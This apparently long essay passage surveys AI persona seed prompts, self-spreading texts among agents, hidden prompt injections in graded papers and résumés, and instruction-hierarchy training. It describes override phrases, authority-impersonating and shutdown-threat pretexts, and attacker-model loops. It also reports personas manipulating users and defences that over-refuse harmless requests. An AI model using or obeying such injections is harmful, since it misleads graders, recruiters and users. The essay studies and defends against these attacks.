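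OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, so something besides the model's release must have changed. Lopez mainly suspects an update of 27 March 2025, just before the rise. On 10 April, ChatGPT gained the ability to remember past chats. Users credited this with helping their personas develop, but the rise had already begun. Cases declined in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. OpenAI brought the model back within days after users campaigned for it, so the decline is weak evidence that the model was the cause.

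### What a pasted text changes

Pasting a seed adds text to the model's context window but doesn't change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Once the model has answered in character, its reply also becomes part of the context and makes the next reply more likely to be in character.

Seed prompts work because the model has already learned many characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that models can represent a wide range of personas but usually default to a helpful assistant, which developers cultivate in later training. A seed can be short because it only has to make a different character fit the conversation better than the assistant does.

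Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, measured such effects by giving eight models surveys from human psychology. Telling a model in one sentence that it was a philosopher did not change its basic beliefs about the world, such as whether the world is good or safe. A 171-word system prompt describing a contemplative outlook raised the models' scores for seeing the world as safe and alive, and shifted more than half of their positions on a second, broader survey.

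The effect ends with the conversation unless something carries the text forward. A user can paste it again or save it in the chatbot's custom instructions, and ChatGPT's memory can bring parts of an old chat into a new one. Agents with their own files can save it there, as Ash did with the link to its constitution. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested texts that told agents to pass them on. Agents did so 55% of the time when they had saved the text in SOUL.md, which is loaded into the system prompt, but only 17% of the time when they had saved it in another file.

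Persona texts can also change a model's weights if a developer trains on them. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on texts in a "bliss" style. Given an unrelated opening that might begin a post about a nonprofit leadership fellowship, the model produced a spiral text that asked readers to share it. A user can't cause this directly by pasting a seed, but a developer could by training on enough of these posts.

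### Whether this is a hijack

A pasted seed is not prompt injection by the usual definition. The user is allowed to ask a chatbot to play a character and does so willingly, so the text crosses no trust boundary. But if the seed leads the model to break the operator's rules, the user has carried out a direct injection or a jailbreak.

The argument for calling it a hijack is that the persona may act against the user. Lopez considers many of the personas harmful because they reinforce false beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who challenged a chatbot's claims about AI sentience with articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed this evidence. Lopez also found a transcript in which a seed immediately brought out a persona, which she thinks then manipulated the user into starting a project to spread more seeds.

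Commenters objected to the word "parasite" because the users take part willingly. One compared the essay to an account of Christianity that treats the Bible as a text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe. Users who think they are helping a conscious being in trouble would naturally post its messages. Lopez replied that consent does not settle the matter, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might also feel happy to spread it.

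Her reply is a good argument that willing users can be harmed, but a hijack also requires the model to act against someone's wishes. A mystical companion may be bad for a user who wants one, but the model is still doing what that user asked. That changes when the seed's author has hidden its purpose. Lopez found one user and persona spreading seeds with explicit instructions to overwrite the reader's picture of reality. Someone who pasted one of these expecting a friendly character would have unknowingly given the model a stranger's instructions. Greshake and colleagues had listed this copy-and-paste route in 2023.

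A persona's manner is a poor guide to whether its seed prompt is safe. The essay *Persona Parasitology* argues that it is the text that spreads, and that the persona is just one of its effects. Texts that get people to share them become common whether or not they do any good, so a sincere and kindly persona can come from a text that harms its users as it spreads.

Standard safety tests could miss this harm too. Lopez-Sola and colleagues let pairs of identical models talk freely for 60 messages, and some pairs drifted into the spiritual language of the "spiritual bliss" state. Afterwards, most of the models with room to improve gave safe answers to dangerous scientific questions more often. A test made up of such questions would rate the mystical model as safer, but it would not check whether the model reinforces a user's delusions.

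### Selection and the user's share

Lopez searched public forums, so she was unlikely to notice a persona that never encouraged its user to post. Her cases therefore can't show how often personas ask users to spread them. She also named heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but had no comparison group of similar people without a persona. When a commenter challenged her claim that most cases were clearly parasitic, she agreed she might have overstated it and revised the essay.

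Other commenters thought much of the effect came from the users. Lopez believed the chatbots had planted an inflated sense of importance in users, while two commenters thought it more likely that the chatbots had reinforced one they already had. One person in the chat-log study had pasted in a lot of text about AI consciousness and superintelligence.

Tests with simulated users give some support to this view. One commenter quoted tests by Tim Hua in which Claude Sonnet 4 did well with users stressed by a divorce or job loss. The same model did badly on Spiral-Bench, where the simulated user is an overeager seeker who gradually begins to rant about delusional beliefs, so the kind of user made much of the difference.

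### Shared training data

Lopez was struck by how alike the personas were, even when their users seemed to have had no contact. Many used the word "ache" for the lack of continuity between chats, and she thought this might be evidence of real experience. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), an online reply, objects that agreement among the personas counts as evidence only if they are independent. Chatbots learn from largely the same text, and the users were sharing seeds. Any model whose training data includes posts from after April 2025 may have learned the vocabulary from them. Lopez had left open whether the word arose independently or spread by copying.

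Output from an older model supports the objection. A commenter on Lopez's essay had posted similar passages about self-awareness from Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, well before the wave. The objection also fits the two-model conversations run by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, in which four of the seven models reached the spiritual state from an open-ended prompt and the greeting "Hello!", with no seed.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested more directly where the themes came from. They had a model, Kimi K2.5, write texts meant to spread among AI agents, then, over many rounds, kept and altered the ones that spread best. The resulting texts were full of resonance, consciousness and science-fiction language about "nodes". To check whether selection had produced these themes, the researchers had the same model write new texts without selection, once with the original instructions and once with instructions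 reworded to avoid suggesting the themes. The table shows the percentage of texts that contained each theme.

| Theme | New texts, reworded instructions | New texts, original instructions | Texts selected for spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, echoes and mirrors | 23 | 29 | 22 |
| Protocols | 99 | 85 | 93 |
| Consciousness and persistence | 53 | 96 | 99 |
| Invented technical language | 75 | 36 | 45 |
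| Science-fiction "nodes" | 85 | 86 | 79 |
| A coming convergence | 45 | 50 | 14 |

Most themes were about as common before selection as after it, so they came mainly from the model that wrote the texts. Other models tended to produce the same themes, though Llama 3.3 was a notable exception. The themes helped somewhat, since texts stripped of them spread less well on average, especially harmful texts, but some texts without them still spread well.

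Training data explains why the personas resemble one another, but models had been learning from similar text for years before the wave began in April 2025. Changes to ChatGPT fit the timing better.

### What a controlled test would need

A test of real seeds should compare each one with a neutral text of equal length and with a mystical text that contains no instructions, all pasted into the same model with memory and custom instructions off. The mystical text is needed because mystical language may produce a mystical reply without any instruction to adopt a persona. A commenter on Lopez's essay gave two models output from a program that generates New Age nonsense, and both replied in a similar style. Scrambled extracts from two esoteric books had no such effect on any model the commenter tried, so the text probably has to be fairly coherent.

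Sydney was the persona of Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023, and its long system prompt leaked. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) gave 12 models either that prompt, the sentence "You are Sydney" or no system prompt. The short version relies only on what a model learned about Sydney in training, whereas the long one describes the persona. Testers could similarly compare a full seed prompt with a sentence that only names a Spiral Persona.

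A scripted user should send the same follow-up messages in every conversation, so that the user's side doesn't vary. Raters who don't know whether a conversation began with the seed or the neutral text should judge whether the model claims a new identity, endorses false beliefs or asks the user to share anything. If a seed truly worked 50% of the time and the neutral text 20%, about 40 conversations with each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test should cover several models, including some from before the wave. The online reply to Lopez also proposes isolating the effect of training data by training two models that differ only in whether their data includes Spiral texts.

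The *Mind Viruses* experiments, published in August 2026, have many of these features, including several models and rewritten texts for comparison. But they tested agents persuading other agents, using texts a model had written for the purpose, and language models did the rating. Susceptibility varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a task or a defined role resisted better than idle ones. The method failed on a local imitation of Moltbook.

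A short paragraph in SOUL.md warning about ideas that try to spread themselves stopped the texts completely, even when the researchers evolved new texts to get past it. An operator could try a similar warning in a chatbot's system prompt, but people who paste seed prompts usually want the persona and may argue with a refusal. A trial of the warning would use ordinary role-play requests as the matched benign set, such as a request for a pirate who tells bedtime stories.

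## Short and long hidden instructions in submitted documents

Unlike someone who pastes a seed prompt into a chatbot, a student or job applicant who hides instructions in an essay or CV wants somebody else's model to read them without that person noticing. This is indirect injection, and the writer benefits from it directly.

The known real examples are short. Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* quotes a news report describing hidden prompts, each one to three sentences long, in 17 papers from 14 institutions. A manifesto would be much longer and would assert a right to replace the grader's instructions. It is hard to tell whether the extra length would make it work better, because long texts also tend to sound more authoritative than one-line overrides and may fit the surrounding document better or worse. An instruction fits if it looks like something the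 document would normally contain, such as an editor's note in a journal article.

### One line in an uploaded file

In 2025, an injected instruction of a line or two was often enough to hijack a model's response. In *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven commercial services through their ordinary websites. They placed one instruction, labelled as a system instruction, in the middle of a Word file, uploaded it and made a generic request, such as for a summary. Depending on the version, the instruction told the model to claim that it could not process the file, reply with an unrelated sentence, send the user to a website, or describe the document as outdated and mostly useless.

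Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the last two, Perplexity followed only the last, and Claude Sonnet 4 and ChatGPT 4o followed none. The last instruction, to disparage the document, worked on five of the seven services, the most of any, perhaps because a model could obey it and still produce the summary. In a further test, Grok 3's reply included a link containing a password that the user had typed earlier.

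The study gives one verdict for each service and instruction, although Kimi's answers varied between identical tests, so it shows which services could fail but not how often. It did not vary length, and all four instructions had the same label, so it compares services but does not isolate the effects of length, tone or fit. The results describe the services as they were in 2025.

### The Wharton grading study

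In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School compared a short injection with a longer one. They had models grade 72 student papers and 72 much longer research papers from SSRN, an online archive. The rubric had five criteria worth up to two marks each. They anchored the scores towards the middle of the scale to leave room for an increase.

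The short injection was one sentence telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and give full marks. The long one was a paragraph that claimed absolute authority over all earlier instructions, demanded a perfect score on every criterion, and ended by telling the model to give full marks without mentioning the message. The researchers tried each text at the beginning, middle and end of every paper, and also had the models grade the papers with no injection. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 (with reasoning off and with reasoning set to low) and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini. With ten gradings per paper, each condition had about 1,440 gradings per model and setting.

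On the three stronger models, the injections raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark out of ten. The long paragraph had more than twice the effect of the single sentence. The researchers used both equally often, so the long paragraph must have added at least about 3.5 points and the single sentence at most about 1.7.

The effect varied widely between models. Opus 4.5's scores barely changed, and GPT-5.2's rose only slightly in some conditions. Gemini 3 Pro raised its scores for the research papers by more than 10 points when the long paragraph was at the beginning or in the middle, but not when it was at the end. GPT-4o mini inflated scores by nearly 20 points on average. The long paragraph was up to six times as effective as the sentence on that model, and it worked best at the end. Position also mattered in skill files, but no single position is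 the most dangerous, given the different results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o mini.

The long text worked better, but the study cannot show that length was the reason, because the long text also made a stronger claim to authority and a more detailed demand. The experiment does isolate the effects of the model and the text's position. The long text was only a paragraph, far shorter than a manifesto of several pages.

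The stronger models mentioned an injection in 1.4% of gradings. They mentioned the short one more often than the long one (2.3% against 0.6%), possibly because the long one included an instruction not to. If a model doesn't mention an injection, a teacher therefore cannot treat that as evidence that the paper has none.

With a different grader, one sentence can have a larger effect than Wharton's paragraph had on the stronger models. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a one-sentence override raised essay marks by an average of 6.43 out of 27, or 24% of the scale. The grading prompt had no protection against injection.

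### More words with the same message

Repeating an instruction makes it longer without changing its message, so it is a cleaner test of length. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, hid a line in AI conference papers by altering a font, so that a person saw harmless text and the model read an instruction. In one experiment, they varied the number of copies in papers that Gemini 3 Flash had first scored below 8 out of 10. One copy raised the score of 58.2% of these papers. Three, five, seven and nine copies raised the scores of 46.8%, 51.9%, 48.0% and 50.6%. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), average ratings stayed between 7.25 and 7.29 as the number of copies varied.

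Adding more filler does not steadily raise the success rate either. *Divide and Inject* (2026), a study of instructions split into fragments, tested attacks with 2,000 to 16,000 tokens of filler. Success peaked at 8,000 tokens, and the effect of length varied with the environment and the attacker's goal.

In a test of 15 files from coding projects, *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found only a weak, statistically non-significant link between the length of the file containing the injected instructions and how often GPT-5.4 obeyed them.

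Extra length may help more when the added text itself influences the model. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) built an attack on automatic graders from 32 invented examples of graded answers, all with full marks. The examples contain no command but are meant to change the grader's standard for full marks, and the researchers expected their number to matter more than their quality. The researchers also tried short commands, but comparing these with the examples would not isolate the effect of length, because commands and examples influence the grader in different ways.

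### Hidden lines in real job applications

The job site Indeed has found hidden instructions in real applicants' résumés. Akdemir and Levy reproduce 13 examples in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (2025). Most are a sentence or two telling an AI to disregard its instructions and call the applicant highly qualified. In every case, the applicant hid the text from recruiters by making it tiny and white. Akdemir and Levy do not report how common such résumés are.

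They then wrote ten injections of their own to test a system that labels how well a résumé meets each of an employer's criteria. Each résumé contained three copies of one injection under the heading "Evaluation Instructions". They counted an attack as successful if it significantly reduced the share of criteria for which the model found no evidence. They ran 120 tests on each injection, covering five OpenAI models and 24 combinations of prompt and output format. The word counts below are approximate, for a single copy.

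| Pretext | Words | Tests in which it worked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive has already chosen the candidate | 65 | 46.7 |
| A mandatory test of the system | 55 | 39.2 |
| A threat to shut the model down | 65 | 38.3 |
| A fake system override | 45 | 36.7 |
| A single parent struggling to buy food | 50 | 30.8 |
| A history of discrimination | 45 | 22.5 |
| A plain order to ignore instructions | 30 | 16.7 |
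| Guilt about crushing the candidate's dreams | 45 | 13.3 |
| A serious illness | 45 | 11.7 |
| A charity that would have to close | 45 | 8.3 |

This study comes close to isolating tone because most of the texts are similar in length and all had the same position and heading. The four that pose as an authority or threaten the model worked in about 40% of tests on average, compared with about 17% for the five appeals to sympathy. The fake override and the discrimination story are equally long, but their success rates differ by 14 percentage points. Length may still have contributed, because the three most successful texts are also the longest.

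Akdemir and Levy noticed that three copies of an injection worked better than one, unlike the paper-review studies, but they did not measure this systematically. The model mattered more than the pretext. Attacks succeeded in 0.8% of tests on o4-mini and 52.1% on GPT-4.1 mini. The best combination of warnings and markers around the résumé text reduced the GPT-4.1 mini rate to zero for these ten injections, but the study did not check how the warnings affected overall label quality.

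### Two tones at the same length

Orders to ignore earlier instructions may now hurt an attack more than they help it. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, a one-line request for a positive review raised 84.8% of the low scores. When the same request followed an order to ignore all previous instructions, it raised 73.4% of them. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) added emphasis, an "ignore previous" order or both to an otherwise identical attack. Most results hardly changed, but a smaller group of attacks became weaker, especially with the "ignore previous" order. Both findings fit Ye and colleagues' explanation that models recognise attack patterns from training.

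The request in a short hidden instruction can affect its success more than its tone or length. Across the five one-line prompts in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, success ranged from 36.7% for a ban on mentioning negatives to 100% for a request for a score of 10.

*The Confidence Vulnerability* (Phan, 2026), a small independent study, compared two tones in much longer texts. It includes an ablation, a test that changes selected features and keeps the rest fixed. Phan inserted a section of about 380 to 406 words into an invented review of drug trials whose authors had financial ties to industry. The section asked that summaries leave out the details of those ties. A caring version warned that disclosure would expose named researchers to harassment. An institutional version cited invented editorial policy and threatened consequences for ignoring it. Each version had one form addressed to AI systems and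 one that did not mention them.

Phan ran five models on the four texts, 5 to 10 times each, and follow-up tests brought the ablation to about 251 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the caring version in all 20 runs and the institutional one in 7 of 20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied once in 40 runs, with the caring version. The other three models complied every time, so the test could not show whether tone affected how often they complied. The full results in *Appendix A* suggest that official language could backfire, because when Sonnet did not comply, it gave exact sums of money in 17 of 20 summaries of the institutional version and in 2 of 19 of the caring one.

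The samples are small, and small samples gave misleading results in Phan's earlier tests. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking and ChatGPT 5.3 Instant each seemed to detect a hidden instruction in a single run, but neither result held up when Phan repeated the test two and three times respectively. The ablation also failed to reproduce an apparent detection by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The difference on Haiku is too large to dismiss as chance, but it comes from one model and one document. The ablation separates tone from length, but its two versions also differ in layout and in the reasons they give.

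Appeals to sympathy did badly in the résumé study, which seems to contradict Phan's result, but the requests were different. Rating an unqualified applicant highly defeats the purpose of the task, but a summary often leaves out financial details anyway, and a kind reason makes the omission look responsible. The best tone for an attacker may therefore depend on the request.

### Messages that belong in the document

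A claim of authority is more believable when it appears to come from someone who might write in that document. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of message on papers, résumés, emails and code changes, with 100 artificial examples of each. In a paper, the hidden text was written as a note from the conference organisers saying that they had decided to accept the paper. In a résumé, it was written as a note from the hiring manager. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4.1 gave the attacker's preferred result.

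| Task | No injection | Plain request | Order to ignore instructions | Message posing as an authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a paper | 1 | 59 | 59 | 79 |
| Screening a résumé | 5 | 18 | 27 | 98 |
| Summarising email | 0 | 0 | 2 | 68 |
| Reviewing code | 27 | 30 | 40 | 86 |

The impersonation also worked on a much newer model, GPT-5.6, succeeding 61% of the time on average across the four tasks, against 8% with no injection. This is a reason not to read too much into the small effects in the Wharton study, which by its own account tested only simple injections. The Wharton paragraph claimed absolute authority over the grader, whereas a note from the organisers gives a reviewer a plausible reason to agree with a decision.

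*LongPIBench* does not isolate the effect of length, authority or fit. Its example message for papers runs to several sentences, names an official source and suits a conference submission, so it differs from a one-line order in all three. To measure the effect of fit alone, a tester could place the same note from the organisers in a conference paper and in meeting minutes, and ask the model to rate the quality of each. Measuring the effect of length needs a separate comparison that keeps the claimed source, request and position the same.

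## Training models to rank their instructions

A forged note from the conference organisers can sway a model because the model has to infer from the text itself whose instructions to follow. Developers try to solve this by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced the idea and ranked the system message first, the user's messages second and the output of tools last.

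### The levels and the rule for conflicts

OpenAI has since added a developer level between the system and the user. OpenAI writes the system message, which holds general rules and safety guidelines. A business that builds on the model, such as a shop, normally puts its system prompt at the developer level. Tool output, including any web page the model opens, ranks last.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule for conflicts as a procedure. B_0 is the set of all possible replies, and C_1, C_2 and so on are the sets of replies that satisfy each level's instructions, from the highest level down. At each level i,

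B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i, if at least one reply is in both sets

B_i = B_{i−1}, otherwise

The model narrows its choice of replies level by level and skips any instruction that would leave it with none.

Suppose a travel agency's system prompt requires customers to pay only through the agency's own site. A user asks the assistant to summarise a hotel's web page in three sentences, and the page contains a hidden line asking AI assistants to recommend payment by bank transfer. The agency's instruction rules out every reply that suggests another way to pay, and the user's request then narrows the rest to three-sentence summaries. None of these recommends a bank transfer, so the model ignores the page's instruction and writes the summary.

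A model has to rank each instruction separately, because a message often mixes acceptable requests with unacceptable ones. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer has told it not to give away answers. A user asks it to solve an equation and reply with just the answer. The tutor should ignore only the request for just the answer and help the user factor the equation.

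Ranking instructions protects less well against an injected instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. If the hidden line asked the assistant to call the hotel the best in town, a three-sentence summary could include the praise without breaking any higher instruction, so the procedure, read literally, would have the model obey. Chang and colleagues placed rules of this kind on a professor's home page, and the rules led ChatGPT to praise an invented shoe brand. Blocking such instructions requires another rule, that text from a tool has no authority to give instructions.

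### How models handled plain conflicts

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the ranking when the conflict is as simple as possible. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as replying in English or in French. One requirement went into the system message, and the other went into the user's message with the task. Using both arrangements of each pair gave 1,200 prompts, and a program could check which requirement a reply met. They also wrote longer, more realistic versions of the prompts.

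Given a single requirement, the six models met it 75% to 91% of the time. When the system message and the user gave conflicting requirements, the models followed the system message in only 9.6% to 45.8% of replies on average. Adding a sentence to the system message telling the model to always follow the system requirement helped somewhat. It raised GPT-4o's rate on the short prompts from 47.0% to 63.8%, the best result in the study. Models seldom pointed out the contradiction, but when GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did, they almost never went on to follow the user.

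In a second experiment, both requirements appeared in one user message, attributed to sources of different rank. The table shows how often three of the models followed the higher-ranked source, as a percentage of the replies that met exactly one requirement.

| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* paper over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
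| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that models respond more to the social standing they learned about from ordinary text than to the roles that developers teach them, but the evidence is mixed. Each requirement came from the higher and the lower source equally often, so a model that ignored the sources would score about 50%. All three models followed the majority more often than the minority, and GPT-4o mini favored the higher source for every kind of social standing. But Qwen-7B followed the chief executive and the intern about equally often, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern more often. The low scores in the first column show that Qwen-7B and Claude followed the user's message more often than the system's, perhaps because the user's message came last and contained the task.

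This deference to status may help explain why messages posing as a hiring manager were so effective in *LongPIBench*. However, the low rates for system messages are out of date. All six models date from 2024, and the two OpenAI models, which had some hierarchy training, did best. On System IFEval, another test of conflicts between system and user instructions, the newer GPT-5-Mini scored 92%.

### How IH-Challenge trains the ranking

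In March 2026, OpenAI published IH-Challenge, a set of tasks for training models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. OpenAI describes three ways this can go wrong when instructions conflict. The model may choose the right instruction but still fail because the task is hard. If another model does the scoring, it makes mistakes that the trained model can learn to exploit. The model may also learn to refuse everything because refusing earns a good score.

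Guo and colleagues therefore built easy tasks that a script can grade. A language model wrote each task, which has a high-priority instruction, a blank for a lower-priority message and a short Python program that grades the reply. One task requires the word "kiwi" in every reply, and another forbids the model to reveal a PIN. The researchers kept a task only if its program correctly sorted sample replies into passes and failures, and they reviewed the remaining tasks by hand. The grade depends only on the high-priority instruction, so nothing in the blank can change which reply is correct.

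During training, an attacker model fills in the blank. It has no safety guardrails, and its own weights never change. For each task, it goes through a loop:

1. It writes a message meant to make the model break the high-priority instruction.
2. It tries the message on the current version of the model and sees whether the script passed the reply.
3. It revises the message and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

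The training program then puts the attacker's final message into the conversation, collects several replies, grades them with the script and adjusts the model towards those that passed. The attacks get harder as training continues because the attacker tests them on a stronger model. The researchers also mix in ordinary tasks, such as writing and using tools, to preserve the model's other skills.

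To discourage the model from refusing everything, the researchers added tasks in which it should comply. In one, the high-priority message contains a password and a note that the password is not confidential. The attacker then rewrites a harmless request to look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses.

To check whether these tasks helped, the researchers trained another version without them. It resisted conflicting instructions slightly better, at 95.7% against 94.1%, so a test of resistance alone would have favored it. But it scored 83.1% rather than 95.0% on harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, and 61.3% rather than 77.3% on helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations.

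### What the training achieved

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Robustness here means the share of conflicts in which the reply satisfies the higher-priority instruction. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6 | 0.7 |
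| Robustness to OpenAI's static test of injections against agents | 44 | 100 |
| Robustness on CyberSecEval 2, a public injection benchmark | 88 | 91 |
| Robustness when developer and user conflict | 83 | 95 |
| Robustness when system and developer conflict | 86 | 86 |
| Chat replies preferred to those of OpenAI's older model o1 | 71 | 66 |

The improvement extended well beyond the simple training tasks. Many of the benchmarks have no script to grade them, and some contain conflicts unlike any in the training set. The model's scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed. Its ordinary chat replies became somewhat less popular, and a second measure of user preference fell from 46% to 40%.

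The unchanged result for conflicts between system and developer messages matters for altered system prompts because an operator's prompt sits at the developer level, where the only written instructions that outrank it are OpenAI's. The training made the model better at holding users to the operator's rules but no better at holding operators to OpenAI's rules.

A score of 100% on the static agent test shows that the model now resists a fixed list of attacks, including attempts to make an agent send malicious emails. Because no score can be higher, the test can no longer show whether a later model is better. A perfect score also doesn't rule out rare failures. If none of 300 attacks succeeded, the true success rate for such attacks could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, an attacker who can keep trying could still get through.

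A fixed list also cannot show what happens when attackers respond to the model's behaviour, so Guo and colleagues recruited 127 remote workers to try to break the rules in IH-Challenge tasks. The workers could revise their attacks after each failure, and those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510 for each combination of task type and system.

| System | Average attempts per assignment | Success per attempt (%) | Assignments in which the worker succeeded (%) |
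|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.8 | 1.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 52.4 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with a monitor | 43.1 | 0.2 | 7.1 |

The training cut the workers' success by about two thirds, but persistent workers still succeeded against the improved model in roughly one assignment in nine. These tasks involved rules such as keeping a PIN secret, not emails to an agent, so the results are not directly comparable with the perfect score on the static test.

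The monitor in the last row was a second copy of the model that checked each reply for violations of the hierarchy. In static tests, adding defences of this kind to GPT-5-Mini-R helped little and reduced the model's capability. Against people who kept adapting their attacks, the monitor stopped more than a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A tester who relied on the static results would probably have left the monitor out.

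The researchers also reversed the reward and trained an attacker model against GPT-5-Mini-R, whose weights they kept fixed. The attacker's success rate began low and climbed steadily during training, though more slowly with the monitor in place.

### Do trained defences only learn what attacks look like?

Li, Yu and colleagues argued in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (January 2026) that some trained defences react to what an attack looks like. If most attacks in the training data come at the end of a prompt or use certain words, a model can score well by rejecting text with those features, whatever it asks for.

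StruQ and SecAlign are defences tested on the open models Llama 3 and Mistral. StruQ uses reserved markers to separate instructions from data and trains the model to favour the instruction part. SecAlign gives the model a good and a bad reply to the same injected prompt and trains it to prefer the good one. Both use fixed sets of training examples, unlike IH-Challenge.

In the main experiment, the researchers put two unrelated, harmless questions in one prompt. The table shows the results, in per cent, for MMLU, a benchmark of questions from 57 subjects.

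| Model and defence | First question refused | Second question refused | First question correct | Second question correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, none | 0.5 | 4.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 | 55.0 | 29.5 |
| Mistral, none | 2.7 | 2.3 | 45.5 | 48.6 |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 | 29.9 | 19.1 |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 | 30.8 | 3.8 |

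When a prompt contained five questions, Mistral trained with StruQ was more likely to refuse a question the later it came. This is understandable, because an extra request at the end of a prompt looks just like an injection in a document. Whether the model should ignore the request depends on who wrote it, but these models appear to have learned to rely on its position instead, so they would seem broken to a user who asks two questions at once.

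The evidence on trigger words is weaker. Li and colleagues report that a word common in attacks, such as "override", raised refusals of harmless prompts by 40 to 50 percentage points in both the trained models and external filters. Their table shows increases that large for only two filters. LakeraGuard flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts containing trigger words, while ProtectAIv2 flagged 13.8% and 53.9%. The trained models refused at most 15.9% of the harmless prompts with trigger words.

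Even for the filters, the trigger words were only part of the cause, because the two sets contained different prompts. Deleting those words from the second set lowered ProtectAIv2's rate by 30 points but LakeraGuard's by only 11, so something else about the prompts was also setting off LakeraGuard.

Li and colleagues also claim that the defences do badly on subjects missing from their training data. They report that average accuracy on Llama 3 fell from 31.6% to 22.4% with SecAlign and to 12.8% with StruQ, and that accuracy on Mistral fell by about half with either defence. Nearly all of these averages match the results of the two-question experiment, so they mostly reflect the same refused second questions. Accuracy on the first questions fell by 8 to 16 points on MMLU, which is better evidence of a general loss because the models refused few of those questions.

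IH-Challenge came out two months later and does not cite this criticism, but it uses the remedy Li and colleagues suggest, training on harmless examples that look like attacks. This seems to have worked for the requests it covers. On TensorTrust, a separate benchmark of harmless requests, GPT-5-Mini-R scored 90%, against 91% before training, so it had not learned to refuse more. OpenAI has not published results from the two-question test for GPT-5-Mini-R, but anyone deploying a model trained this way could run that test in an afternoon.

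### Rules in the prompt and rules in the training

An operator can write a rule into a system prompt, inspect it and change it for each product. But the rule is text in the same context window as the attack, and anyone who can edit the prompt can delete it. Fujinuma and colleagues found that a long list of such rules only modestly reduced the success of poisoned skills.

A trained rule applies in every conversation, and an attacker who controls only text cannot edit it. The operator can't read or edit it either, and can only find out what the model learned by testing it. Training also takes resources that few operators have, so most depend on the developer to do it.

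Rules for ranking instructions work best together with rules about what to refuse. GPT-5-Mini-R's unsafe behaviour fell to 0.7% when it had a written safety policy. Its training taught it to rank the policy above the user's request, and the policy specified what to refuse.

Adding defensive text to the prompt helps less once training has improved how a model ranks its instructions. Guo and colleagues tried repeating the higher-priority instruction after the untrusted message, and describing the hierarchy in the system message. Repetition made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. For GPT-5-Mini-R, the trained version, the added defences brought smaller gains in robustness and larger losses in capability, and some made the model both less robust and less capable.

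### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers also write long documents about how they want their models to behave. These are manifestos in the sense used here, but they affect models mainly through training. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It names Anthropic, operators and users as the parties whose instructions count. It says Claude should generally trust them in that order, although users keep some protections that operators cannot remove.

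Under the constitution, Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as orders it must follow. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but decide what to do based on what the operator and user want.

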